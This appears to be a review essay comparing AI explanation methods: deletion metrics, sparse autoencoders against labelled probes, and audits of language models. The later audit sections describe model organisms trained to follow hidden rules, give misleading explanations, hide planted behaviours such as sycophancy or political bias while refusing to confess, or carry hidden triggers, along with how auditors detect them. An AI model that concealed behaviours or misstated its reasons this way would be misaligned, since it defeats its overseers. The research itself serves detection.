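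On the two sets of small images, GEEX was slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients. The paper attributes this to GEEX using 5,000 points along the path, while Integrated Gradients calculates exact gradients at only a few, so Integrated Gradients might do as well with more steps. On ImageNet, GEEX's improvement over random order was 82% of Integrated Gradients' with blurred replacements and 94% with noise, and more queries narrowed the gap. In this test, scores can therefore largely substitute for gradients if the user can make thousands of calls per image.

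### Whether black-box methods optimise the metric

Mehri and colleagues left black-box methods out of their benchmark, partly because of the computation they require, but more importantly because these methods "can be seen as directly optimizing the faithfulness metrics". RISE, for example, hides parts of the image and measures how the score changes, as a deletion test does. Mehri and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A similar concern applies to PPCEF in the CEL benchmark, because its search used the same kind of model that scored its results.

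Using masks is evidently not enough for a method to do well on a masking metric, although the concern that it helps is reasonable. On ResNet50 and the other three networks, LIME and KernelSHAP did worse on deletion than the plain input gradient, even though they also hide parts of the image. HSIC and RISE both learn from randomly masked images, but on ResNet50 HSIC led on deletion and RISE on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion.

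White-box methods can also match the metric. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves which methods are optimal for the deletion metric on linear models. If the test replaces deleted features with zero, RISE, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient are all optimal. If it adds random noise instead, the plain input gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

For an applicant with income 2 and savings 10, setting income to zero lowers the sum inside the loan model's sigmoid by 1.0, and setting savings to zero lowers it by 2.0. Savings therefore ranks first, as it does under Input × Gradient. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to income changes the sum by 0.25 on average, and adding it to savings changes the sum by 0.1, so income ranks first. This ranking matches the order of the slopes and doesn't depend on the applicant's actual figures.

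Real networks are not linear, but Picard and colleagues also found that the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods on ResNet50 changed substantially with the replacement for deleted pixels. The replacement also mattered in the GEEX results on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad did worse than random order with blurred replacements but came within 0.06 of Integrated Gradients with noise. The blurred image was also the baseline for Integrated Gradients and GEEX. To be consistent, a benchmark that excludes RISE for resembling the metric would have to check its gradient methods for the same problem.

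Mehri and colleagues would have done better to test black-box methods on their segmentation measure alone than to exclude them. This measure compares heat maps with object outlines on 5,000 images, without masking anything, and its results can differ from the deletion results. On one large transformer, their correction improved a Grad-CAM variant's deletion score from 44.5 to 48.7 but lowered its segmentation score from 60.3 to 46.7. At the speeds measured on ResNet50, 5,000 explanations would take about 12 hours with RISE and 80 minutes with HSIC, though both would be slower on larger models.

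*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which introduced the Sobol method, objects that segmentation tests assume a network relies on the same regions as people do. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate heat map will score badly. DiFull avoids both this problem and the one caused by masking, since it doesn't mask anything and the irrelevant cells are known from the way the network is built.

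RISE did badly on DiFull, which gives the Goodhart argument some support, though it was run with a fifth as many masks as in the GEEX comparison. Newer results are evidence against that argument. RISE did well in the 2025 tests by Anani and colleagues, which included a version of the grid game, and LIME and KernelSHAP had an advantage in the pointing game of *Playing the Network Backward* before the maps were put on a common grid. Neither game scores a map by masking the image, so black-box methods can do well even when the metric doesn't work the way they do. But coarse maps have an advantage in both games. A fair test would have to run black-box and gradient methods on DiFull at the same resolution, with enough masks for the black-box maps to stabilize.

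## Sparse autoencoders against methods trained on labels

Some explanation methods look for concepts, such as dogs or French text, inside a language model instead of tracing one output back to its inputs. A linear probe learns a single concept from labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of possible concepts from unlabelled text. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that probes detected concepts far better than autoencoder features did. But using the labels just to choose which autoencoder feature to read closed about 90% of the gap. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of method the same labels from the start and found no meaningful benefit from adding autoencoders.

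### How each method finds a concept

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe for dogs gives each number a weight and calculates

score = sigmoid(w · h)

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w · h is the sum of their products. The loan formula has nearly the same form. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with and without dogs and adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

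Difference-in-means, or DiffMean, is a simpler way to use the same labels. It subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it, and uses the result as the weights. If the averages are (3, 1) for texts with dogs and (1, 2) for texts without, the weights are (2, −1). A token with activations (3, 1) scores 5, and one with activations (1, 2) scores 0.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a longer list of features, z, most of which must be zero for any given token:

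z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part adds up the feature values, so it pushes most of them to zero. The intuition, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that a large collection of text contains many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few. After training, another language model reads the texts where a feature's value is highest and writes a short description, such as "Arabic text".

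Someone who wants to detect dogs can search these descriptions for a suitable feature without labelling anything. A probe needs labels, so comparing the two partly tests the effect of having labels. But the autoencoder has already been trained on a large amount of data. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) puts the training data for Gemma Scope, the public autoencoders used in AxBench, at around a billion activations. The probes in AxBench learned each concept from 144 short texts.

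### Concept detection in AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google, with 500 concepts for each layer. They took the concepts from a public list of Gemma Scope feature descriptions, so every concept began as the description of one autoencoder feature.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that included it. The 72 negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary responses to other instructions. The test set had about 72 other texts, including a few hard negatives that use a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

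The benchmark measures AUROC, another name for AUC, so 0.5 is again chance. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it uses to find the concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | labelled texts | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | labelled texts | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | labelled texts | 0.938 |
| Prompting | the concept's name, given to GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | labelled texts, to choose a feature | 0.917 |
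| Bag of words | word counts in labelled texts | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | texts with the concept | 0.912 |
| LAT | training texts, ignoring their labels | 0.712 |
| SAE | the feature that the description came from | 0.695 |
| PCA | texts with the concept | 0.652 |
| Integrated Gradients | labelled texts, to train a classifier | 0.426 |
| Input × Gradient | labelled texts, to train a classifier | 0.246 |

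ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. LAT and PCA find directions along which the activations vary most.

The two gradient methods did worse than chance even though they used labels. This may be because they add up absolute values, which ignores whether a token counts for or against the concept.

The bag-of-words method almost matched SAE-A without using the language model's internals, which suggests that the labelled texts were fairly easy to tell apart. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in generated text. One possible bias is authorship, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A supervised method could gain from recognising which model wrote a text as well as the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits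 this problem, but Balasubramanian and Feizi counted only two to eight of them per concept in a ten-concept version of the benchmark.

### What labels add to the same autoencoder

SAE-A is the same autoencoder as SAE. Wu and colleagues added it for fairness, because the other methods had a training set. It uses the labels as follows:

1. It records the highest value that each feature reaches in each of the 144 training texts.
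2. It calculates every feature's AUROC on those texts.
3. It keeps the feature with the highest AUROC and uses it on the test texts.

The labels don't change the autoencoder's weights. The model, the dictionary of features and the test texts also stay the same, so the difference between SAE and SAE-A measures the value of choosing a feature with labels.

| Model and layer | SAE | SAE-A | Probe | Share of gap closed |
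|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 | 0.940 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 | 0.933 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 88% |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.917 | 0.940 | 91% |

On average, labels raised the autoencoder's AUROC by 0.222, leaving it 0.023 behind the probe. Most of the original gap therefore came from access to labels. The remaining gap is roughly the effect of limiting the autoencoder to one feature from a fixed list, when a probe can use any weights.

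Labels probably help so much because many automatic descriptions are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If AxBench had used that description, GPT-4o-mini would have written texts about researchers, and the feature would have scored badly on them. The wrong description would not have lowered a probe's score, because the probe would have been trained on texts about researchers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoder's low score.

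SAE-A also benefits from having many features to choose from, about 16,000 for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values, then using labels to pick the single best feature for each concept. The partly random autoencoders reached an average accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal ones and 0.50 for guessing. Testing on new texts does not remove this effect, because a random direction that lines up with a concept by chance will keep working. SAE-A's score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder had learned the concept before anyone supplied labels. Comparing that score with SAE-A's score on a partly random autoencoder would show how weak the evidence is.

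The labels did not help with steering, which means changing the model's activations so that it writes about a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAE scored 0.165 and SAE-A scored 0.157, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a newer steering benchmark, also used labels to choose autoencoder features, but it gave the other methods an extra advantage. It tested broad concepts such as animals and countries. On Gemma-3-1B, the chosen autoencoder features scored 0.99 out of 2, and five rival methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59. The rivals steered towards points around the average activation of texts about the concept, whereas the autoencoder's points were centred on zero. Random directions around the same average scored 1.39, so most of the gap on this model seems to come from the average. Random directions did substantially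 worse on the other three models. A fairer comparison would give the autoencoder the average too.

### Labels made from a concept's name

Labels for a known concept can be very cheap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 generated examples at about $0.008. Balasubramanian and Feizi's system, HARP, can write its own examples. It is a language-model agent that can also search a database of activations and do simple arithmetic on them. For ten AxBench concepts, HARP received only the concept's name, wrote 25 sentences in closely matched pairs with and without the concept, and calculated a difference in means.

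HARP reached an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.704 for the autoencoder feature that the concept was named after. Neither method saw the benchmark's labels. One weakness of the comparison is that the HARP agent's sentences may resemble the test texts unusually closely, because the agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote AxBench's positive examples. Balasubramanian and Feizi also did not try using the 25 sentences to choose an autoencoder feature, which would have made the two methods' access to data more equal.

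Withholding labels from the autoencoder is therefore rather artificial when the user can name the concept and has a language model available. It is more useful to ask whether an autoencoder still adds anything when every method has labels.

### The same labels on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues addressed this question with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

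Their autoencoder-based probe uses the labels to select the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, then trains a logistic regression on those features. The five baselines work directly on the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. The probe and the baselines all receive the same labelled examples and read the last token of the text.

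A sparse autoencoder calculates its features from the model's activations, so the features cannot contain any information about the text that the activations lack. The features could still help by organising the information in the activations into concepts, which should matter most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

To measure this benefit, Kantamneni and colleagues used a rule they call the "Quiver of Arrows". For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with both would pick the autoencoder probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC. Choosing by test score would hide this loss, because the practitioner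 would be using the test labels to choose.

The rule does not work if the validation data are misleading. The researchers therefore compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression when testing the effects of wrong labels and changes in the type of text.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Effect of autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 examples | best on validation | slightly worse |
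| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | best on validation | no meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | best on validation | no meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to 50% flipped | direct | no meaningful improvement |
| Changed texts | eight tasks, some translated | direct | often worse |

With ample data, the rule picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. In the harder conditions it picked one for up to 40 tasks, but average performance did not improve. The researchers had chosen the autoencoders' settings partly by their average test scores, which should have favoured the autoencoders if it had any effect.

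An autoencoder feature can fail when the texts change. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 in their French translations. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not show that the feature was specific to the English phrase.

The most favourable result for autoencoders came from a public dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some of which were mislabelled in the original data. Three language models voted on the correct answers, and their vote disagreed with about 25% of the labels. A single autoencoder feature was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences.

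An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may explain it. When their own autoencoder probes could use every token in a text and the baselines could use only the last, the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. Adding a baseline that could also use every token reduced the figure to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had depended on seeing more of the text.

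Newer autoencoders have not clearly changed this result. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend across eight designs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a pilot that compared another design with a standard one on a small model, using 113 labelled tasks. The pilot found no gain when probes could use one, two or five features.

### The reply that autoencoders are for discovery

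In a 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that both studies test the wrong task, detecting a concept that the researchers have already named. They think autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline or an auditor looks for unexpected behaviour.

Their main example is an earlier study by the same five researchers. They trained an autoencoder on text such as headlines, selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and turned descriptions of those features into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful.

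Unreliable features are also less harmful in this kind of work. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines for protests and check whether those get more clicks, without using the feature again. In concept detection, every error the feature makes lowers its accuracy.

This is a good argument for judging autoencoders on a different task, but it does not show that they are better at that task than other methods. A fair test would have to withhold three things from every method:

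- **Labelled examples of the concept**, since a probe could learn from them.
- **The concept's name**, since a language model can write its own examples from it, as HARP did.
- **The texts used for scoring**, since a method could otherwise propose patterns that occur only there.

All the methods would also need the same unlabelled texts, the same language model for writing descriptions and the same number of guesses. They could all receive outcomes such as click counts, because these do not reveal which concept matters. General knowledge is the hardest thing to withhold, because a language model may guess that surprising headlines attract readers without examining any headlines. Researchers can reduce this problem by training an unusual behaviour into a model and withholding its description from every method.

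Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a similar test. They used two methods to find differences between an original model and a version trained to give risky financial advice. One method used a language model to list and group the differences between the two models' answers. The other passed the answers through an autoencoder and looked for features more common in one model's answers. Both methods used answers to the same 1,000 prompts, and the researchers scored the resulting hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

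Both methods found the harmful advice. In a second test, both missed a trained assumption that the user was female, which rarely showed in the answers. Across these tests and a comparison of two Gemini versions, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The autoencoder tended to find details, such as more frequent table-drawing characters, while the language model described broader behaviour, such as organising information in tables.

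Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had reached a more favourable conclusion. Their autoencoder method found bigger differences than two language-model baselines, at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved baseline and a different measure. The earlier measure was the difference in how often a behaviour appears in the two models, which combines two properties:

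difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Frequency is how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it then points to the right model. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported frequency and accuracy separately.

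Balasubramanian and Feizi tested concept discovery inside a single model. They gave HARP and an autoencoder-based method the average activations of a passage, without the text or any concept names, and had each method list the passage's five main concepts. HARP's lists covered the passages better and contained more important concepts, both for Wikipedia paragraphs and for summaries of US congressional bills. HARP's database held 26 million activations, far fewer than the autoencoder was trained on.

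The result for the bills is less convincing than the one for Wikipedia because HARP had relevant data that the autoencoder lacked. HARP's original database contained few legal documents, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some after noticing that HARP found nothing close to the bills' subject matter. They present this as an advantage of HARP, since an autoencoder would need retraining to use new documents. That is a fair point for a user with a new kind of text. To match access, though, they could have trained the autoencoder further on the same legal documents or reported HARP's score without them.

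## Language model audits with and without access to internals

Auditors of a language model look for behaviour that its developers did not intend or did not disclose. Researchers usually test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have fine-tuned (trained further) to show a particular behaviour. One example is the risky financial advice model that Kempf and colleagues examined. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model, they can check whether an auditor identifies it, or how well the auditor predicts the model's decisions on new inputs.

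The auditor is often another language model. It can question the target, and some experiments also give it a white-box tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or a gradient method. If the auditor does better with the tool, better questions might still have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and warn that the improvement may not show that the internals contained information that questioning could not bring out.

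Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and the model rejects every applicant under 25. An auditor who prompts it only for general comments on the applications doesn't discover the rule, while a tool that highlights the applicant's age reveals it. If the model would have output "because the applicant is 23" when prompted for a reason, the tool's advantage comes only from the auditor's failure to ask for one.

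### How Pando controls the model's explanations

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of the two AxBench models, to follow hidden yes-or-no rules. Each input has ten fields describing a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and the model answers whether to buy the car, watch the film or treat the request as a policy violation. Each rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. A two-field rule might recommend new cars with more than 300 horsepower and used cars with less than 200.

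The models fall into three groups of 240, which differ in what they say when an auditor asks for a reason:

- **Faithful explanations.** The training examples gave the true reason after each answer.
- **No explanations.** The training examples contained only the answer, so a request for a reason mostly produces nothing or an invented reason.
- **Misleading explanations.** The training examples gave a confident reason from another tree, which shares no fields with the true one.

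To ask for a reason, the auditor starts the model's reply with the model's answer and the word "because", then lets the model continue. This technique is called prefilling.

Every agent that audits a given model then goes through the same procedure:

1. It receives the same ten randomly chosen inputs, together with the model's decisions on them.
2. It may receive one extra item, which is either the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool on those ten inputs.
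3. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write down the rule.
4. GPT-4.1 applies the written rule to 90 other inputs. The agent's score is the share of the model's decisions that it predicts correctly.

The prompts are identical apart from the extra item, so one agent cannot beat another by asking more questions or by having better instructions.

### An upper bound on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of a white-box tool. Let D be the ten inputs with their decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

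0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reveals about the decision to someone who already has D, V and X. The gain cannot be negative, because the best predictor can always ignore the tool. It also cannot exceed the average amount by which the tool's output changes the estimated probability of a "yes". Pinsker's inequality bounds that change in terms of the conditional mutual information.

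If a faithful explanation states the whole rule, the decision on any new input is already certain, so the tool adds no information and the maximum gain is zero. If the tool adds 0.02 nats of information (a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats), the maximum gain is √0.01, or ten percentage points. Since even a tiny amount of information allows a sizeable gain, the bound is most useful when the information is zero or almost zero.

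The bound applies to ideal predictors. A real agent may overlook patterns in the ten examples, and a tool can help by pointing them out. The tool can also distract the agent and lower its accuracy.

### Accuracy by tool and condition

Zhong and colleagues tested two gradient methods. The plain one measures how strongly each input word affects the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. The other, RelP (relevance patching), replaces the ordinary backward pass with one that propagates relevance, much as LRP does for images. The logit lens translates the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Circuit tracing follows the features that contribute to an answer through the model's layers.

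The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
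| Nothing, but a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. RelP's gain over the examples alone was largest when explanations were faithful, at 6.4 points, but in that condition the auditor could do better by asking the model for its reasons. The gradient methods beat the best questioning only when explanations were absent or misleading.

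The last row of the table gives the results of a program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it assumes that the rule is a tree. Without explanations, it came within a point of the plain gradient, and it beat the plain gradient in the other two conditions. RelP beat the program by 2.6 points without explanations but by only 0.2 with misleading ones. A better reasoner may therefore have been able to get some of what the gradients added from the examples alone.

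They did help the agent identify the fields in the rule better than the tree search did. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree search 68.0% and the language model with examples alone 61.6%. Accuracy rose less because knowing the fields is not enough to know the thresholds. A four-field tree has 15 splits, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. At that depth, every method in the table predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

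RelP's advantage also depends on the number of examples. With three examples instead of ten, it led the examples-only agent by about 10 points in the conditions without useful explanations. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50.

The white-box agents did not see the model's explanations in any condition, so the faithful column compares adding explanations with adding a tool. It does not show whether an agent with both the explanations and RelP would do better than 81.8%.

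### Why most of the white-box tools did not help

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues looked at the importance scores the methods gave to individual fields in the car models. A useful score should be high when the field is part of the planted rule. After accounting for which field it was and what value it had, whether a field was in the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% in the plain gradient's and about 2% in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. For example, "price" might score higher than "colour" whatever the rule. Autoencoder scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance.

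For autoencoders and the logit lens, this suggests that the problem was the signal itself, not GPT-5.1's ability to use it. This is less certain for circuit tracing, because its output was so long that the researchers had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it. They also left circuit tracing out of the score analysis. A shared pipeline is fair in that no tool gets a better prompt, but it may still favour tools with short outputs.

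The fine-tuning may also have affected the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the released Pando models without explanation training had lost some general ability, with chat quality at 86% of the original model's. When prompted for a reason, one of them produced no text, which is not much like what a capable model concealing its reasons would do. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same rules but less damage, and reran nine tools. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. This is a correlation, but it means the logit lens might do better on a less damaged model.

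### AuditBench: naming a behaviour instead of predicting decisions

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Pando's. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

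An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audits each model. It can always chat with the model, and in most runs it also has one of 12 additional tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is correct. The agent audits every combination of model and tool 16 times. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate does not measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model.

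| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without any chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

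The three scaffolded tools performed best overall, and none of them uses the target's internals. They beat their unscaffolded versions, which had the same kind of access, by about 17 to 23 points. Agents often fail to use the tools available to them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it.

The scaffolded tools also gave the agent more material, because the 25,000-token limit does not count tool outputs. One call can return a set of answers that the agent would otherwise have had to collect one at a time. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting the number of black-box queries. The objection is fair when comparing information sources, because the number of queries varies along with the tool. It matters less to a developer who wants the most successful auditor and can run the extra queries.

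One of the planted behaviours, scepticism towards AI regulation, illustrates the elicitation confounder. In one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when a sparse autoencoder was added. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found it in 15 of 16 runs. A study that compared only the first two conditions would have credited the autoencoder with a large improvement and missed that better elicitation revealed the behaviour more reliably.

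### Results depend on the target's training

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confessions. The five white-box tools had quite different effects on the four resulting groups of models:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confessions | White-box average compared with chat only |
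|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | weaker | within 1 point |
| Documents | stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Someone who tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that white-box tools help. The black-box results also vary. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

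*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence for 61 smaller models trained with seven techniques. The effectiveness of white-box tools still varied substantially after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Training closer to normal practice often made the behaviour harder to find.

Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of language models and tested their causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then predicted whether a given edit would change a behaviour, using either the conversation alone or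 the conversation plus up to five calls to a white-box tool.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools, and none improved the predictions on either of two target models, although all three had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. The tool outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. An agent that could change the prompt or the activations could have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, which would have made the comparison meaningless, so they allowed only tools that read activations. Their negative result therefore does not cover steering, and they did not test gradients.

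### A turn budget that hardly limited anyone

Wang and colleagues tried to account for the effort of using a white-box tool by counting each request for its output as two turns in an audit. They planted one of three biases in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that answer medical questions: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent had 15 turns to find the bias, and each question to the model used one. A judge scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. The study covered 163 models, with three audits of each under every condition.

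Each tool request counts as two turns, which would force the agent to choose between asking a question and looking inside the model if turns were scarce. But the agents without tools used an average of only 3.4 turns, and none of them used all 15. At the start, every agent saw ten example answers, and the agents with tools also saw some tool output without using any turns. With a limit of four turns, two tool requests would have left no turns for questions. With 15, the study mostly measures what a tool adds when the agent can already ask plenty of questions.

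All three tools (honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens) helped to identify the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one age audit, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the case. The agent concluded that the model was biased towards prescribing lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

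The racial bias was also the easiest to find without tools. The models' written reasoning mentioned race in 79% of the biased answers, but age in only 9%. The tools therefore helped with the bias that already tended to appear in the written reasoning. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in Pando, possibly because Wang and colleagues did not include RelP or the plain gradient, the two methods that did well in Pando.

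### Adding access and replacing it

All these experiments, except for one column of Pando, measure what a tool adds to access the auditor already has. A developer's own safety team would want to know the same thing, because it can always query the model. A regulator might have to choose between demanding a model's weights and demanding a query interface, so it needs to know how well one form of access replaces the other.

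Whether access to weights can replace queries and whether it adds anything to them are separate questions. Suppose a set of models contains 100 flaws, and an auditor with queries and an auditor with only the weights each find 60. The two forms of access are equally good as replacements for each other. If both auditors find the same 60 flaws, an auditor with queries gains nothing from the weights, but if only 20 flaws overlap, the weights add 40. Equal scores for separate forms of access therefore do not show that combining them is pointless, and a tool that adds nothing to a strong baseline may still be an excellent substitute for it.

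Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, compared audits based on a network's weights with audits based on its answers. They trained small networks with 433 parameters to check radiotherapy requests against four safety rules, and planted flaws in 18 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited the networks without being able to run code. It received the weights and no answers from the network in one condition, and in the other it could submit up to 150 requests but did not see the weights.

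The auditor examined eight of the flawed networks under both conditions. Five ignored a rule or used a wrong threshold, and the auditor found all five flaws with either form of access. The other three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of inputs on which the network approved requests that it should have passed to a physicist. The auditor found one trigger from the weights and a different one from queries. Each form of access therefore revealed six of the eight flaws, and the two together revealed seven. The trigger found from queries is a weak success, since the range the auditor reported was 4.5 times too wide.

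Access to the weights also let the auditor repair flaws, which queries alone do not allow. Across the full set of 18 networks, it corrected all 16 flaws it had found from the weights, typically by changing three parameters. But it was slower with the weights and struggled to clear healthy networks, clearing two of five without being pressed for a verdict.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave GPT-6 Astra a calculator that could run short programs on a network. The networks predicted deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, and the researchers had planted unusual relationships in the data, such as a risk that rises only above a certain laboratory value. In one condition, which the paper calls white-box, the calculator contained the network's weights and a function that returned its predictions. In the other, which it calls black-box, the calculator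 contained only the function. The comparison therefore measures what access to the weights adds when predictions are already available.

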